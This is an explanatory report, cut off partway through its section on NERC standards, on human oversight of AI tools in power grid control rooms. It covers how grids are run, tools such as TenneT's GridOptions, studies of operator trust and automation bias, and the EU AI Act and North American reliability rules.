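# Human oversight of AI in power grid control: operator trust, the "operator error" label and AI that monitors AI

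## How a power grid is run and where AI now takes part

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to customers over high-voltage transmission lines and lower-voltage distribution lines. The grid itself stores very little energy, so generation and consumption must match at every moment, and no line or transformer may carry more than its limit for long. Control room staff maintain this balance and keep equipment within its limits. In the United States alone, about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

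AI tools now do some of the forecasting, warning and choosing in control rooms, while a person remains answerable for the result. In this report, the *operator* is the certified person in the control room who monitors the grid and orders actions on it. (Much of the literature also uses "operator" for the company, which this report calls a utility or grid company.) The *primary AI* is the system that recommends or carries out grid actions and therefore needs oversight. A *monitor* is any second system, AI or not, that checks the primary AI's inputs, outputs or behaviour and can issue a warning, block its actions or switch it off.

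### One cycle of grid control

Grid control is a loop that repeats all day, starting with measurement. Remote terminal units in the substations send power flows, voltages and switch positions to the control room over the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) network. These data refresh every 4 to 10 seconds in the control rooms that Choi and colleagues describe. Phasor measurement units take readings more than once a second, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*.

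Raw measurements never quite agree with one another. Sensors fail, messages go missing, and the computer model of the network may be out of date. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line whose meters show 58 megawatts flowing although the circuit breakers that connect it appear as open. One of the two must be wrong. The state estimator deals with such conflicts: it is software that computes the most likely present condition of the whole grid from incomplete and noisy measurements. In its standard form it finds the set of voltages *x* that minimises

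J(x) = Σᵢ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the reading that circuit laws would produce if *x* were the true state, and σᵢ is the typical error of that meter. A precise meter therefore counts for more than a poor one, and a reading that stays far from its computed value comes under suspicion. Transmission control rooms typically finish this step within 60 seconds and solve around 99.9 percent of cases. The later steps all start from the estimate, so an error that survives here spreads to them, and to any AI tool that takes the estimate as its input.

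The next step, contingency analysis, tests N-1 security, the rule that the grid must stay within limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers write N-0 for the intact grid. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts each and now carry 60 each. Losing one would push 120 megawatts onto the other, so the pair fails the test and the operator has to reduce the flow, even though neither line is overloaded yet. The software repeats this calculation for a long list of possible losses, usually within minutes.

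Choi and colleagues break the operator's decision into steps: judge whether a value is out of bounds, ask why, work out what will follow if the condition persists, find the procedure that fits, test the options by simulation, consult other operators, issue the instruction and check the result. The options include changing the output of power plants (redispatch), switching lines and, as a last resort, disconnecting customers. This takes minutes and sometimes much longer, often in conditions that make careful thought difficult. An operator has eight screens on average, besides the large wall displays. A transmission control room may receive about 1,000 alarms on an ordinary day. Choi and colleagues estimate that the number may have passed 100,000 a day during the Texas winter storm of 2021, but they based this on the size of the network, not on a count of alarms.

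A circuit breaker moves in a fraction of a second, while a power plant needs minutes to change its output. The next measurements show whether the action worked. Operators also work in a slower loop of hours to a day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid company, begin checking each evening whether the next day's forecast flows will stay within limits.

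Faults happen too fast for either loop to handle. When lightning strikes a line, a protection relay detects the abnormal current and opens the breakers, usually within about a tenth of a second on high-voltage lines. Neighbouring relays exchange signals so that they disconnect only the faulty section. No one approves the action because there isn't time. Engineers call it a misoperation when a relay fails to act or acts when it should not. A relay responds to electrical conditions regardless of what or who caused them, so it is not a monitor in the sense given above.

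Like relays, remedial action schemes act without waiting for an operator's approval. They carry out a preset step, such as disconnecting a generator, when a defined condition occurs. The model of the western North American grid that NREL used for its simulations contained 265 of them. Such automation has long been an ordinary part of grid operation. An AI that chose its own actions would differ from these systems, whose logic engineers fix and test in advance for specified conditions.

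### Decision support, co-pilot and active control

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's bulk power grid and certifies its operators. A white paper it published in 2024 sorts the use of AI into decision support, co-pilot and active control. In decision support, the system advises and a person decides and acts, while in active control the system operates equipment directly, with or without a person's approval.

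"Co-pilot" lies between the two and is the loosest of the terms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) makes it somewhat more specific with a scale for power, rail and air traffic. At the bottom of the scale, the AI gathers and combines information and may propose a choice, but the person alone carries it out. In the middle, which the paper calls joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act, and each has to track what the other is doing. At the top, the person directs automated functions and takes over when they fail. A tool that drafts a switching order for the operator to confirm would be hard to place on either scale, because its place depends on how much real choice the operator has when confirming.

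### Tools in service, on trial and in research

CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, surveyed 109 participants, including 58 grid companies, from 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. In *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, its working group then selected five uses for their maturity and the industry's interest: renewable energy forecasting, assessment of the grid's dynamic security, alarm management, visual inspection of equipment, and congestion management. Most of these uses inform the operator's decisions rather than control grid equipment directly.

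Individual tools show more clearly who does what. The table draws on Viebahn and colleagues for TenneT and on *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) for ERCOT, the grid company that wrote it and manages 90 percent of the electric load in Texas. For two tools from NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, it draws on Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, and the NREL report.

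| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (TenneT) | Grid model and power forecasts for the next day | 20 to 30 switching schedules, with the line loadings each would produce | The operator, who may choose a schedule or none | In service |
| Battery and flexible-load forecasts (ERCOT) | Real-time operating data | Forecasts from two hours to one week ahead | ERCOT staff; the tools issue no orders | In service |
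| Price-anomaly detector (ERCOT) | Inputs to the dispatch software, and real-time prices | Suspected errors and their likely causes | The market validation team | In development |
| eGridGPT (former NREL) | An operator's question, alarms and current grid data | Analyses and suggested options | The operator | Research |
| SEA-IT (former NREL) | SCADA alarms | An alarm dashboard | The operator | Research; no reported use in a control room |

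GridOptions is the most relevant system here because it recommends actions on the transmission grid itself. It addresses congestion, which occurs when a line would carry more than its limit, either in the intact grid or after a single loss. Redispatch relieves congestion but costs money, while switching is nearly free. The lines entering a substation connect to heavy conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation electrically, which pushes power onto other paths. Switching is hard to plan because there are many possible combinations and each choice limits the options an hour later.

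TenneT confined the first version to nine substations in a part of its 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. Each run takes about an hour and goes as follows, in the account of Viebahn and colleagues:

1. The software calculates line loadings for every permitted arrangement and every time step of the next day, both N-0 and N-1. To do this quickly it uses the "DC" approximation, a simplified set of equations that leaves out voltage problems. It discards arrangements in which a single loss would cut off part of the grid.
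2. It keeps a smaller set of arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It links these into schedules. Each arrangement at each time step is a point in a graph, and each move to the next time step has a cost Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ, where the cᵢ stand for such things as line loading and the number of switching actions and the wᵢ for the weight each receives. A shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest route through the day. The software repeats this with many random sets of weights, since operators differ on how much switching a lower loading is worth.
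4. It groups similar schedules and picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. The commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operation recalculates those few with the full "AC" equations, and a dashboard shows the results hour by hour, in yellow or red where loadings pass a warning threshold.

None of these steps relies on a model trained on data. GridOptions is a search method, which is AI only in the broad sense. For oversight, this means that its likely weak points are its inputs, the forecast and the grid model, more than any strange behaviour learned in training. The recalculation in the fifth step also acts as a limited monitor, since it checks the search's output by a more exact method and marks what looks unsafe. However, it cannot catch an error in the forecast, because both calculations start from the same one.

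Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include Viebahn of TenneT, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter service in a transmission control room. They place it at the lowest level of their scale, where the operator has full control. They describe the deployment of such tools as "still in its infancy" and say GridOptions still lacks measures of its own uncertainty and reliability. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* puts it and similar tools in "the assistance mode". *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 percent. Viebahn and colleagues, who developed the tool, also report a significant improvement, for a small area, over the strategies operators already knew.

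"Full control" still needs some qualification. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) argues for a short list of grid arrangements, because comparing thousands of candidates in real time is impractical if an operator may rearrange the grid every hour or every 15 minutes. The operator then chooses freely from a list that software wrote, and has little means of knowing what it left out. How operators handle such advice is an empirical question, but they depend on the software even when the AI never operates a switch.

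Other countries are not clearly further along. A review by NESO, which runs Great Britain's electricity system, found that existing switching-optimisation tools, particularly those using the full AC equations, are still too slow for same-day or day-ahead planning, and that their interfaces are poorly suited to control rooms. GridOptions avoids the speed problem by covering few substations and leaving the AC calculation until the end. Researchers have also tried learned methods. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates a system, modelled on a game-playing program, that searches ahead through possible switching actions, ranks them and runs an N-1 check on each result. The operator can simulate a candidate action before making the final decision.

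ERCOT also uses AI for forecasting, which is further removed from direct control of the grid. Its two tools estimate how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. They update hourly, with forecasts at five-minute intervals for the next two hours and at hourly intervals up to a week ahead. The tools average forecasts from several machine-learning models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. An operator who expects batteries to supply power through the evening peak is relying on these forecasts, whether or not anyone thinks of them as AI advice. The anomaly detector addresses abnormal prices, most of which ERCOT traced to wrong input data in its dispatch software. ERCOT also found that some problems could escape its current rule-based checks for more than six months. The same document lists real-time advice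 to operators from language models only as a potential use.

The former NREL's eGridGPT is an attempt at that. A language model trained on past data lacks information about the grid's current state, so Choi and colleagues designed software that fetches current data and runs the control room's established tools. If an operator asks whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance, the system writes a short program to run the stability study. If the study shows cascading outages, the system writes another program to look for a remedy through redispatch or switching, and a simulated copy of the grid can be used to test the answer. SEA-IT applies the same approach to alarms and runs on local computers. Choi presented both in June 2026 but did not name a control room that uses either. The hurdles he listed may explain why: utilities keep such systems off the cloud for security reasons,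 confidentiality agreements restrict access to the data needed for training, and no AI has trained on the rare emergencies where help would be most useful. PJM (2024), the grid company for much of the mid-Atlantic United States, was similarly cautious after its own experiments and expected that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

### AI that acts without approval

People manage the transmission grids discussed here, using conventional automation for the fastest actions and AI for some forecasts and advice. Neither these accounts nor the news coverage up to December 2026 provides a clear case of an AI that switches transmission equipment or redispatches power plants on its own authority, so it is wrong to call these grids "AI-managed". Such a system could still exist, since utilities share little about their control systems with outsiders and a small pilot on a distribution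 network could easily go unreported.

Two uses of AI are borderline cases of active control. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes grid companies that have begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. "Isolate" could mean that the AI locates the fault for an operator or that it opens the breakers, and only the second would be active control. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* presents an in-house AI with which the Swiss grid company Swissgrid optimises its use of control energy, the reserve power that corrects imbalances between generation and consumption. Balancing is continuous and quick, so it suits active control. Whether Swissgrid's tool counts as active control depends on whether an operator confirms each call for reserve.

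AI does act by itself on the customer's side of the meter. RAND studied systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, these systems more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by around 10 percent. A mistake by one system affects one building, but if many systems made the same mistake at once, control room operators would see a sudden change in demand.

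Much of the remaining activity is research or planning. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects in July 2026 under its Genesis Mission, including the Electric Power Research Institute's "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems. "Agentic" usually refers to AI that carries out a series of steps by itself, but a research award does not authorize it to control live equipment. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to apply machine learning to planning new grid connections, a process that takes months or years.

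The number of scenarios to examine will probably create pressure to give AI a larger role. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told the Genesis Mission summit that uncertainty about demand, generation and weather can produce billions of plausible scenarios, and that operators today evaluate only a handful. Leyli-abadi and colleagues nonetheless want GridOptions to be shown to be reliable as an adviser before anyone explores more advanced modes. A RAND simulation study gives another reason for patience, which isn't specific to any one tool. As more of the simulated grid companies adopted AI, the whole grid began to perform worse because companies without AI struggled to understand their neighbours' unexpected actions.

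## How operators decide whether to rely on an AI

An operator who receives advice from a tool such as GridOptions can follow it, check it first or set it aside. Researchers who study this choice distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act. An operator may distrust a forecast but still use it because no other is available, or trust a tool but not use it because a written procedure already covers the case. Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires, but to measure reliance they need a record of what people did, ideally including occasions when the advice was wrong. Studies of power grids rarely have such a record.

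### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of trust in automation is a common starting point. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their definition of trust as the belief that a technology will help a person reach their goals in uncertain, complex situations. Lee and See were more interested in matching trust to what the system can do than in raising it. This report uses "calibrated trust" to mean reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand.

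Lee and See added two refinements. *Resolution* is how closely a person's trust follows differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a tool that is right 80 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 percent of the time. *Specificity* describes whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator might rely on a tool's line loadings but not its voltages, or on its advice for an ordinary evening but not for a storm.

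In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is rejecting automation that would have helped. Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a function without proper regard for the people who must work with the result. For example, it would be abuse if a utility cut the number of operators on a shift because its AI was usually right, and the remaining staff had no time to check the AI's advice. A later investigator might still see only an operator who relied on the AI too much.

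Two operators can also treat the same tool differently from the first day. Wenskovitch and colleagues use Hoff and Bashir's distinction between dispositional trust (a person's general readiness to trust automation), situational trust (based on present circumstances) and learned trust (based on experience with the system). Only learned trust reflects how the tool has performed, and an operator needs many cases to build it.

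### When checking is worth the effort

Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of checking it. Checking pays when

p × L > c

This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only a share *d* of errors, the left side becomes p × d × L.

Suppose the AI is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an operator sees ten a shift. An operator who checks them all will find one error every 20 shifts on average, but has about a 37 percent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of finding none in that time. If each check takes three minutes, checking takes half an hour per shift, or about ten hours for each error found. Under the rule, checking is still worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong action outweighs the loss of ten hours of the operator's time, as the harm from overloading a transmission line easily could.

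Operators still check less over time, because 199 of every 200 checks only confirm the AI's recommendation. Each check takes effort during the shift, but the operator never sees the incidents that checking prevents, and most of the benefit goes to other people. After some weeks without an error, the operator's estimate of *p* may fall well below one in 200, and if it falls far enough, the rule favours not checking at all. Once the operator stops checking, only errors that cause visible trouble can correct the estimate. The operator also gets less practice at solving the problem unaided, and knowing that a monitor is running may further weaken the motive to check.

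A more accurate AI makes it harder to keep checking. At one error in 1,000, the same operator would find an error about once in 100 shifts, after 50 hours of checking. If all operators stop checking, each of those errors reaches the grid. With a much worse tool, wrong once in 50, no errors would reach the grid as long as operators checked everything well.

The average error rate also does not show where the errors occur. Suppose that 4 percent of recommendations concern unusual conditions, in which the AI is wrong one time in ten, and that it is wrong only once in 1,000 otherwise. The overall rate is still about one in 200, but about 80 percent of the errors occur in the unusual cases. An operator who checked only those cases would make two checks every five shifts and find an error in one check out of ten. Calibrated trust would look something like this in practice, but the operator must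 be able to recognise conditions that are unusual for the AI, which may look ordinary to a person.

Experiments support the role of effort in the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI assistance. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. That effort went into fixing errors, which differs somewhat from looking for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a finding closer to the rule, that users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently.

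### Following wrong advice, and failing to act without advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A grid operator would do this by opening a busbar coupler on the AI's advice although another screen shows a nearby line out of service. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. This could happen if an alarm dashboard left a real fault out of its summary.

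Errors of commission are easier to study than errors of omission. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a strict measure of commission that counts only the cases in which a person first gives the right answer and then changes it to the AI's wrong one. To study omission, researchers have to set up a problem that the system does not flag and see whether anyone notices. Most of the experiments below therefore concern commission, although what a tool fails to flag may matter just as much to an operator sorting through alarms.

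Overreliance can also turn into disuse after one visible failure. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 200 recommendations, but its first error comes to light after 50. The error rate the operator has seen is then four times the true rate. An operator who rejects all of the AI's advice from then on will reject, on average, 199 sound recommendations for every bad one. Researchers call such general distrust algorithm aversion. It is a mistake only if the AI does better than the operator's own method, which is hard to establish in a control room because many different actions can solve the same problem.

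### Studies with grid operators

Three pieces of work come closest to the control room. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested a recommender, the Artificial Intelligence-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), in a simulated control room. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) presents the laboratory's later research on training in the same room. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions with its own operators.

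| Work | Participants | Behaviour and performance measured | Opinion collected | Deliberately wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAT | One engineer | Time, actions taken, remaining violations, heart rate | Ratings of trust and workload, interviews | No |
| PNNL training research | Operators from four utilities | Answers to a trainer's questions during simulations | Discussion with the trainer | No AI advice involved |
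| GridOptions | Eight operators, three of them for some measures | Success on 11 tasks; for three operators, the steps they took | Ratings of trust (eight), workload and usability (three) | No |

ACAT proposes remedies for the violations that contingency analysis finds. An algorithm works out a series of corrective actions, a neural network checks these for follow-on problems, and the tool displays the result as text. It was an early prototype, trained on a single test grid. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes the participant as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had control room experience. After a training session, he worked through seven scenarios of varying difficulty, both with and without ACAT, on different days.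 He always had a paper operations manual available and was free to ignore the tool.

He often did ignore it. He was somewhat slower on average with ACAT, but the difference was not statistically significant. In five of the seven scenarios he rated ACAT lower than the written procedures on every component of trust, with averages between 1.73 and 2.29 on a five-point scale, against 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. After the first scenario he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as those of the procedures, but these ratings dropped in the second and soon settled at the lower level. This resembles the slide into disuse described above, except that no single failure clearly caused it.

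The participant gave several reasons. ACAT too often recommended disconnecting customers, a last resort he didn't need in any scenario. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants. It also identified equipment by number rather than by the substation names operators use, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. He said interpreting ACAT's output took longer than carrying out a solution without it. If checking advice takes longer than solving the problem from scratch, the advice has little value even when it is correct.

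Wenskovitch and colleagues call this disuse and argue that ACAT helped in some scenarios. They penalized each solution for how much it changed the grid. In one scenario the penalty fell from 369 without ACAT to 182 with it, although the participant took 918 seconds instead of 468. He had already solved that scenario once without the tool, so memory may account for part of the improvement. In another scenario he saw the version with ACAT first, and the penalty was still lower with it, at 491 against 568. But the penalty rose with ACAT in four of the other five scenarios, so his low trust looks at least partly justified. Results from one person cannot show how other operators would behave.

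PNNL's current work studies operators' behaviour more systematically but has not yet tested their reliance on AI. The laboratory wants operators to maintain appropriate trust, "minimizing misuse or disuse" (*Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid*). In the research Fallon presents, a trainer questioned operators during simulations about what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next, and rated their answers on a five-point scale. The operators were strongly oriented towards action and moved quickly from describing the situation to planning a response.

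A new course in critical thinking will also record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence. One score is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of displays in both sequences, FP is the number only the operator's sequence includes, and FN is the number only the ideal sequence includes. If the ideal sequence has five displays and an operator opens four of them plus an irrelevant one, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The same method could show whether operators open fewer displays when an AI's recommendation is on the screen, which would be direct evidence of reduced checking.

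TenneT's evaluation has the advantage of testing a tool in real use. All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part, in the control room. None failed a task. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Their trust score was 69.2 out of 100, which Viebahn and colleagues describe as moderate. As a group, they were not very familiar with AI tools, neutral about relying on AI and positive about its potential. Workload and usability were rated excellent, but by only three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did so well on the tasks.

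These results show that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would notice bad advice, because no test case included any. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this in future work. In one observation relevant to checking, the three operators whose steps the researchers recorded followed the expected sequence almost exactly, but sometimes skipped the final view, which shows the precise switching actions, because they already knew those actions.

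Operators can reasonably skip this check as long as the options stay the same, and TenneT deliberately kept them the same in the first deployment. The developers explained in Viebahn and colleagues' earlier paper on the tool that an operator has to understand each unfamiliar schedule thoroughly before using it, and that a new set every day could be overwhelming. The software therefore recalculated a fixed shortlist each day, which TenneT would revise less often, perhaps monthly, after evaluating new schedules with the operators. This moves much of the checking to a calmer time and makes it less work, but it could also make a changed entry easier to overlook.

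### Experiments in which the advice was wrong

The best evidence on how wrong advice affects professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the clearest estimate in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The ten correct suggestions resemble an operator's first weeks with a good tool, but the 30 percent error rate that followed is far higher than a control room would accept.

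Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained planted errors. The newsletter AI-Rx gives their average accuracy as 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for those who received error-free suggestions. The difference between these figures is 11.6 points, but the newsletter gives it as 14, possibly after a statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect accuracy on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with faulty suggestions would be about twice as large.

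Both groups in that trial had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether physicians would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured unaided performance. Correct advice greatly raised the chance of an accurate decision, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. An AI that is right 199 times in 200 could therefore improve an operator's decisions on average and still cause incidents that the operator would have avoided alone.

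*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias when it compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the measured rate of automation bias was at most 9 percent in each sample. Answering first may have protected them, though the task differs from reading mammograms in too many ways to be sure. If it does help, an operator might sketch a solution before opening the AI's list, though this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

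*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Operators are experts with a great deal at stake, which is a reason not to apply the most alarming figures to them. The mammogram study is evidence to the contrary, since its participants were radiologists reading the kind of image they read at work.

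Experience probably matters too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study in breast imaging, found that more advanced training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but it had only about 20 participants. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which studied routine practice, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance and those of physicians who did not. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the AI, but it does not show that they would have caught its errors.

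Most of these studies also used written cases without time pressure. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the randomised evidence on physicians has relied mainly on static text or structured tasks. Grid operators work on a system that keeps changing, while alarms come in and colleagues phone. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that findings conflict on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and that the effect may depend on the task.

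### Whether explanations improve calibration

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy for both misuse and disuse. An operator who can see why the AI recommends an action should find it easier to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The evidence better supports explaining what a system can and cannot do than giving reasons for each recommendation.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) supports the first of these. Sixty participants worked with an AI in a simulated surveillance mission. Some had read documentation about it, some had trained with it and the rest had no preparation. Both prepared groups formed sophisticated strategies sooner than the unprepared group. The most valuable information was how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. However, those who had trained with the AI took more risks and reported a weaker understanding of how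 it worked.

The wording of a warning can also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong, describing this as either its accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasizing the risk limited the AI's influence more. "Wrong once in 200" may therefore keep operators more alert than "99.5 percent accurate", though the two are equivalent. PNNL's AI literacy training also has trainees sort examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, to learn what its errors look like.

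Explanations of individual outputs have a weaker record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written reasons do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the ACAT work, Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that greater transparency may not be enough to build trust and that developers should also consider improving the tool's performance.

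The checking rule suggests why the results differ. An explanation helps if it lowers *c*, by making a recommendation quicker to verify, or if it gives the operator a better estimate of *p* in that case. A display of the line loadings that would follow each switching action could lower *c*, and an accurate warning that today's conditions lie outside the AI's training data could improve the estimate of *p*. A fluent argument for the recommendation may do neither, because an AI can produce one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

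Using even a good estimate of *p* can have side effects. An AI can withhold its advice when it is unsure, a method known as selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but that clinicians missed more real problems (false negatives). This may be because people take silence for an all-clear, which would be an error of omission. A grid tool should therefore probably tell operators when it is withholding advice, and why.

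GridOptions shows operators a range of options, with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The argument is plausible, since operators who compare options have to look at the loadings, but nobody has yet reported testing it with operators. Researchers could do so by mixing a few bad schedules with many good ones and counting how often operators choose a bad one or reject a good one, with and without the evidence on the screen.

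## What the rules ask of the human overseer, and what a person can do in the time available

An operator who rightly doubts an AI's recommendation still needs the authority to reject it, enough information to choose a better action and enough time to carry it out. European law, North American reliability standards and official guidance each cover part of these needs. Only some are binding, and the text that addresses human oversight of AI most directly does not yet apply to power grids.

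| Text | Addressed to | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that develop high-risk AI systems | Law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| NERC reliability standards | Grid companies in North America | Binding, not specific to AI |
| New York Public Service Commission order, September 2026 | The state's electric, gas and water utilities | Binding, but only a duty to report |
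| Guidance by CISA and eight partner agencies, December 2025 | Companies that run critical infrastructure | Voluntary |
| Connecticut petition, October 2026 | The state's utility regulator | A request for an inquiry |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. A safe stop is difficult on a grid because stopping an AI halfway through a series of switching actions may leave the substation in an arrangement that nobody has studied. A simpler controller may therefore need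 to take over.

The Article places no duties on the operator. Article 26(2) requires the grid company, as the "deployer", to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the causes include individual, motivational and organisational factors that the provider does not control. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the grid company decides how many people work a shift and how many alarms each person handles.

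A breach would also be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that showing automation bias often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. For grid congestion, there may be no single right decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is still hard to define clear standards for when oversight is "effective". A provider might therefore supply everything on the list without showing that operators catch the AI's errors.

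It is also unclear which grid tools the Article covers. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* explains that a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and seriously disrupt ordinary activity. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. GridOptions relieves congestion at low cost, so it may fall outside this description. A monitor that blocks unsafe switching fits it better, so the Act could regulate the monitor but not the AI it checks.

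The 2024 Act could also be read to cover AI that produces switching schedules. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* cites a definition that begins with components that fulfil a safety function, but the Act also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, as a bad switching schedule might. The Commission's draft guidelines support a narrow reading. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls them a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk.

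The duties for this category were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The 2024 Act also largely exempted systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A tool that enters service before December 2027 may therefore remain exempt for years.

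### NERC's standards

North American grid companies must already follow standards that NERC wrote with people and conventional software in mind. In the United States, these standards become enforceable once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with certified operators. PER-005 requires systematic training, including emergency training with simulators at companies responsible for the most critical flows.

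Under TOP-001, a transmission company must keep its area reliable, either by acting itself or by instructing others, who must comply unless the instruction is unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. The company must ensure that someone assesses the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. If a flow exceeds a limit whose violation could spread trouble across the wider grid, the company must bring it back within the limit in a set time of no more than 30 minutes.

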